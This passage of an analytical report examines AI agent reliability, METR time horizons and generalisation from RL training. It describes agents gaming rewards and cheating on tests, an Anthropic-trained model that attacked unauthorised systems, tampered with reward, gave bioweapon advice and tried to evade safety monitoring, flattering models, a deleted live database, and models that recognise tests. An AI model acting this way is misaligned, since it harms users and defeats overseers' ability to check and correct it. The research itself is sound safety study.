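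All of these tasks succeeded, so this is not a failure rate. An intervention might correct a serious mistake or add a detail the researcher had left out of the request. But it does show that agents in the field often succeed with a person's help, whereas most training tasks require the agent to finish alone. OpenAI also excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may include much of the open-ended research that is hardest to judge.

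OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads the results on these research tasks as flat. A flat rate could hide some progress if researchers hand over harder work as models improve. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and three-quarters of its tasks are easy. Its overall success rate is 70%. If the two rates then rise to 90% and 50%, but half the tasks are now hard, the overall rate is still 70%. OpenAI grouped tasks by the time a person would need, which only partly corrects for this, because two tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. But any flat result could be explained away like this, so Naam's reading would still count against claims of a rapid acceleration.

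By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. But running time measures resources used and is only weak evidence of results. Researchers also ran more experiments, but they had much more computing power. High-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

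Anthropic measures AI's role in its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

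Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model may overrate the contribution of another copy of itself, and records seldom show who had the idea that made a project work. It would be a useful check to have outsiders rate a sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings.

The 26% also doesn't measure a gain in speed. If it were a share of working time and Claude needed no supervision, removing that work would make the whole process 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or lower because supervision takes time. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic too.

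### A large port that could be checked

The port of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in July 2026 was a success on a much larger task. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. A port changes a program's language but keeps its behavior, so it is unusually easy to check.

The old version of Bun shows almost everything the new one should do. Tests that run JavaScript through Bun don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests can check both versions. Where there is no test, a developer can give both versions the same input and compare the output. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors before the program runs. An agent can therefore work through the program piece by piece and find many of its own mistakes within minutes.

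This is close to the "replication training" that Barnett and colleagues proposed, but with a product that people use. It shows that a model can complete a large task when each part can be checked. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where somebody first has to decide what the program should do.

### Training on real use

Every working session with a model produces evidence about whether the model helped. The user may keep its edit, rewrite it or complain. A developer with many users can turn these reactions into rewards and train on them, which is one way to pursue the on-the-job learning that Dwarkesh Patel favors.

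Cursor first did this with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, the Cursor team described a simple reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favors making a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

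In March 2026, the team reported using a similar method for its coding agent, Composer. The team releases a version of the model to users, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it against benchmarks and releases it again, as often as every five hours. In tests on users, the agent's edits stayed in the code about 2% more often, and users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but the model had already been trained extensively on simulated tasks. The results don't show that training on real use works better than training on simulated tasks, because that would require giving another copy of the model an equal amount of extra training on simulated tasks.

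Training on real use removes most of the differences between the spreadsheet bug as a training task and the same bug at work. The code, the tools and the vague requests are real, and nobody has to simulate the user. The generalisation gap should therefore shrink, but the grading gap remains, since a user's reaction isn't the same as the true value of the work. The training data also includes only tasks that people already trust the model with.

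Each situation also occurs only once. The user reacts to a single answer, so GRPO has no group of attempts to compare, and the trainer has to compare the score with a prediction based on other sessions instead. If users normally accept 90% of simple edits and 30% of difficult ones, the trainer should credit an accepted edit with 0.1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. A trainer who can't distinguish the two kinds of request will partly reward the model for receiving easy ones.

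Users' reactions are also noisy. People abandon good edits because their plans change, and accept bad ones because they are in a hurry. If users accept 50% of a model's edits and 51% of a new version's, a developer would need about 39,000 independent sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. This is feasible for a popular coding product but not for most specialized work.

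Some consequences also arrive too late. If the developer updates the model every five hours, the reward can't reflect invoice errors discovered at the end of the month. The developer could wait longer, but by then the model that made the mistake would be many versions old.

Training on sessions with real users doesn't prevent reward hacking either. The Cursor team at first threw out sessions in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make one when it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team changed the reward in both cases. The second problem is harder to fix, since a model should sometimes ask before it edits.

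Training on approval also rewards a model for pleasing people instead of helping them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A coding agent could similarly win approval by saying that a bug is fixed, if the user accepts the edit without running it. As people review less of what agents write, their acceptance becomes a less reliable measure of whether the work is correct.

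Privacy limits which sessions a model developer can use. Session records can contain a company's source code, customer data and plans, and a trained model might later reproduce some of these for someone else. Companies with the most sensitive work are therefore the most likely to refuse to share their records. Training on real use may cover ordinary programming long before it covers a bank's accounts or an AI company's unpublished research.

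## Reliability and conduct outside training conditions

The less people review what an agent does, the more they depend on it to do the same job correctly every time, cope with small changes, and report its own failures. An average success rate doesn't measure any of this. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its users soon learn which tasks to give it. The second has a 60% chance on every task. In five attempts at each task, the second agent succeeds at least once on 99% of tasks but all five times on only 8%, while both figures are 60% for the first agent.

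RL should make a model more consistent on its training tasks, because GRPO gets a training signal only from tasks where some attempts pass and others fail. That consistency may not carry over to other tasks.

### The same task five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out another 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

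Each agent attempted every task five times, with random word selection turned off where the developer allowed it. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five equivalent ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each attempt, they asked the agent how confident it was.

If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the researchers average this over all tasks. The first agent in the example scores 1. The second would score 0.04 with unlimited attempts, or about 0.23 with five per task, because chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are.

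Consistency was low for all 15 models. A broader reliability score, which also covers robustness and confidence, improved moderately on τ-bench over 24 months of releases but barely on GAIA. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions each time, but in a different order. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but rewording the request considerably lowered some models' success. This may be because models encounter many tool errors during RL, while each training task usually has only one wording.

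The agents' confidence became more accurate on average, but that alone doesn't help a user decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 70% confidence on every task. On GAIA, the agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures hadn't noticeably improved, and it was worse in some of the newest models.

The consistency measure also gives a score of 1 to an agent that always fails. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, but some small models may have failed more consistently. The study also used one harness per benchmark, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the newest models it tested, now have successors.

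Recent models broke fewer of the airline's rules. Serious violations were rare, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Rare failures can still cause most of the harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. If 99% of failures cost $10 and 1% cost $100,000, the average failure costs about $1,010, but a tester who observes 50 failures has a 61% chance of seeing only the $10 kind.

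### Horizons at 50% and 80%

METR reports success at different task lengths as a time horizon. The 50% horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it expects success four times out of five. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the length of the task and h for the 50% horizon, such a curve has the form

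success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.58, a very flat curve that predicts success on 96% of one-minute tasks, 63% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

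The simplest model of compounding errors assumes that length is the only source of difficulty and that the agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate. Under those assumptions, the agent's 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, so other differences between tasks must matter. One commenter on METR's announcement calculated that the agent had solved a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. Another pointed out that the two-to-four-hour tasks are mostly cybersecurity tasks, so the kind of work may explain some of the apparent effect of length.

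An 80% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent will complete a given task four times out of five. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks about that long, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was closer to the first agent in the opening example than you would expect from its horizon.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 would give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Neither that figure nor the published horizons are a sound basis for deciding what to delegate when a job requires 99% reliability.

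Time horizons grew quickly in 2026 and became harder to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that enlarging METR's collection from 170 to 228 tasks raised the 50% time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

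The time-horizon scale is uneven at shorter lengths too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Where difficulty barely changes with task length, a small change in ability can also move an 80% horizon a long way, so the difference between 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max means little.

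A more basic objection is that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work unforgiving. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* emphasises limitations that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and very few tasks penalise a single mistake. METR adds that its human times come from people new to each task, and that an employee who knew the project would usually be faster.

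Results from OpenAI's own research show how much the choice of tasks matters. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Progress was faster than the flat trend Naam saw in the company's earlier figures. Even so, these estimates put the agents' 50% horizon on these tasks in October at no more than a few hours, well below METR's estimate for a model released in February. Success also varied by kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam now argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. The two sets of human times aren't directly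 comparable, but a company that used METR's figure to decide how much to delegate would probably delegate too much.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving rapidly on some tasks but remained weaker on work that required judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful.

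### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its measured time horizon depended mainly on how cheating was scored. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task rules out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it obtained information about the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness.

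| How METR scores an attempt with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; it discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks most useful to METR for measuring a capable model. It could also bias the estimate upward if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly. Counting cheating as failure could bias the estimate downward, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had tried. For a customer, failure is the right score, since an agent that finds the expected answer to a test hasn't done the work. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours then reflects the model's conduct as well as its ability.

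METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

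### How cheating spreads

Some habits that RL reinforces are narrow, such as relying on BabyAI's list of valid actions. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can generalize much more widely, because it raises reward in so many environments. Suppose that half of a model's training tasks have a fault it can exploit, and that honest work passes 30% of the time on any task while exploiting a fault passes 90% of the time. A model that always works honestly passes 30% of its attempts, while one that first looks for a fault, and works honestly if there isn't one, passes 60%. Training will favor the second approach even though the two do equally well on every task without a fault. Builders try to remove such faults before training, but those they miss may reinforce a general habit of looking for exploits, as well as a few bad answers.

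In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested what happens when many faults remain in the training environments. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus with large-scale RL in 80 environments from the company's real training that they knew were exploitable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run whose developers made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

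After learning to cheat in training, the model behaved worse in other settings. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it went beyond the systems it was allowed to use and attacked others to get the answers. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons because a grader seemed likely to reward it, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Its written reasoning focused strongly on getting a high score.

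In tests with no clear grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the model appeared to behave well. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research, or seek reward beyond the task at hand.

Qi and colleagues based their simulations on real incidents from 2026, when agents under test exceeded what their testers had authorised and, in some cases, reached outside organisations' systems. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributing cause. The comparison with the starting model supports this but doesn't isolate the cause, because the trained model had also received much more RL. Training a second copy of the starting model for the same amount in repaired environments would show how much of the change came from the faults.

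Qi and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own environments to find faults before training, and monitor the records of the model's attempts during it. Because some cheating will get through, they also recommend "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions openly permit the shortcut. Taking the shortcut then isn't disobedience, so training should be less likely to teach the model to ignore what people want. The method leaves the faulty grader in place, so the model can still learn to take the shortcut.

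### Safety learned in conversation

Developers have traditionally taught models safe behavior largely through conversations, where the model helps, refuses or warns the user. An agent often faces the same choices in a form that is harder to recognise. If an engineer asks a model whether to delete old invoices without a backup, it will probably advise against it. But an agent sixty steps into fixing a spreadsheet bug may find that a full disk is blocking its tests, and that it can free space by deleting a folder whose name doesn't show that it holds those invoices. Nobody has asked the agent about safety, and it can do harm without writing anything objectionable.

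Conversation is the source domain and tool use is the target domain, in the terms of Ben-David and colleagues. A low rate of bad answers in conversation guarantees little about tool use if the model represents the two differently. Rabanser and colleagues point out that evaluations have had a similar bias, because most test whether a model complies with harmful requests or flatters its user, and fewer test how much damage it does when it fails at a legitimate task. One of their examples is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

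*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data while acting as autonomous agents. These case studies show that such failures still occur in models that have had safety training, but they can't show how often. They also don't establish that moving from conversation to tool use causes the failures, since the scenarios differ from ordinary conversations in other ways, such as how much is at stake.

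The model Qi and colleagues trained is more direct evidence that good conduct in one setting can hide bad conduct in another. They say it was very hard to tell from normal behavioral tests that anything was wrong with it, even though it took part in every simulated version of the recent incidents. The important difference between the settings was whether a grader was present, and an agent working on a task is more likely to encounter a grader than a model having a conversation is.

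Developers can also train a model to be cautious in situations that call for it, as Awadallah and colleagues did with their web agent. But the Cursor agent learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, which shows that a model can learn to appear cautious for the wrong reason.

### Tests that look like tests

A test of conduct is meant to predict how a model will behave when it is not being tested. The prediction fails if the model can recognize the test and behaves differently during it.

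If a model shows no misconduct in 500 independent tests, the result normally rules out a true misconduct rate above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But if the model recognised 400 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence of its conduct at work, and they rule out only rates above 3%. If it recognised all 500, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise those too.

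RL gives models practice at recognizing tests, because training tasks and tests are both staged, self-contained and graded. OpenAI's alignment team reports that partly trained versions of several frontier models explicitly reason about what the grader will reward. A model that has learned to look for signs of a grader may notice the same signs in a safety test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

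A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would in real work, if it decides that nothing in the test is real and no one can be hurt. Some misconduct in simulations may therefore be less serious than it looks. This explanation applies less to the model trained by Qi and colleagues, which attacked outside systems even after describing them as real.

One response to models recognizing tests is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes such changes to Petri, Anthropic's tool for automatically auditing models' behavior. This may work for a while, but developers can confirm that it does only by looking for signs that a model recognizes a test, and the clearest sign is what the model writes in its reasoning. If developers penalized such remarks in training, a model might stop making them but still recognize the tests.

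For this reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. It also finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was open enough for OpenAI to notice. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR argues that no outside test before release could settle whether it had, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Monitoring real use helps because the work is already real. OpenAI had already found incidents by monitoring internal use, and it shared them with METR.

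### Too little generalisation, or too much

These failures have two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave well in training but failed to carry this over to unfamiliar situations, or it may have learned to pursue a high score and carried that over successfully. The identity from the first section separates the two. A failure to generalise lowers the grader's average score on real tasks, E_Q[R], which widens the generalisation gap. If the model instead pursues the score on real tasks too, E_Q[R] stays high while the true value of its work, E_Q[V], falls, which widens the grading gap.

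The results on consistency favor the first explanation. Whatever an agent's goal, it gains nothing by failing when a request is reworded, or by failing at a task it completed the day before. Anthropic's researchers have asked whether models will fail as a "hot mess", taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal, and much of what Rabanser and colleagues measured would fit that description. The gap between conversation and tool use can also be a failure to generalize, if the model doesn't classify a dangerous command as something it was trained to avoid.

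The second explanation is more convincing for the model that Qi and colleagues trained. A confused agent would be unlikely to carry out long sequences of actions that all served to raise its score. What the model learned in 80 environments also transferred impressively to simulations built around different incidents, although the lesson was not a useful one. Its conduct depended on whether there was a grader, as one would expect if it was pursuing the score.

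The starting model behaved well in the same simulations, so something the model learned in RL had displaced conduct it already had. A defender of the first view could reply that the model had kept its good conduct but failed to extend it to tasks with a grader. That description is true, and both things can happen in the same model, but it doesn't explain why the starting model behaved well.

To test whether a model's mistakes come from pursuing the score or from failing to generalise, an experiment could keep the task the same and change only the information the model has about the grader. If its actions change to fit that information, it is pursuing the score. If its mistakes stay the same or change without any pattern, it is more likely to be failing to generalise. The difference matters when developers choose what to do next, because adding more varied training tasks with faulty graders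 would give a score-pursuing model practice at cheating in more situations.
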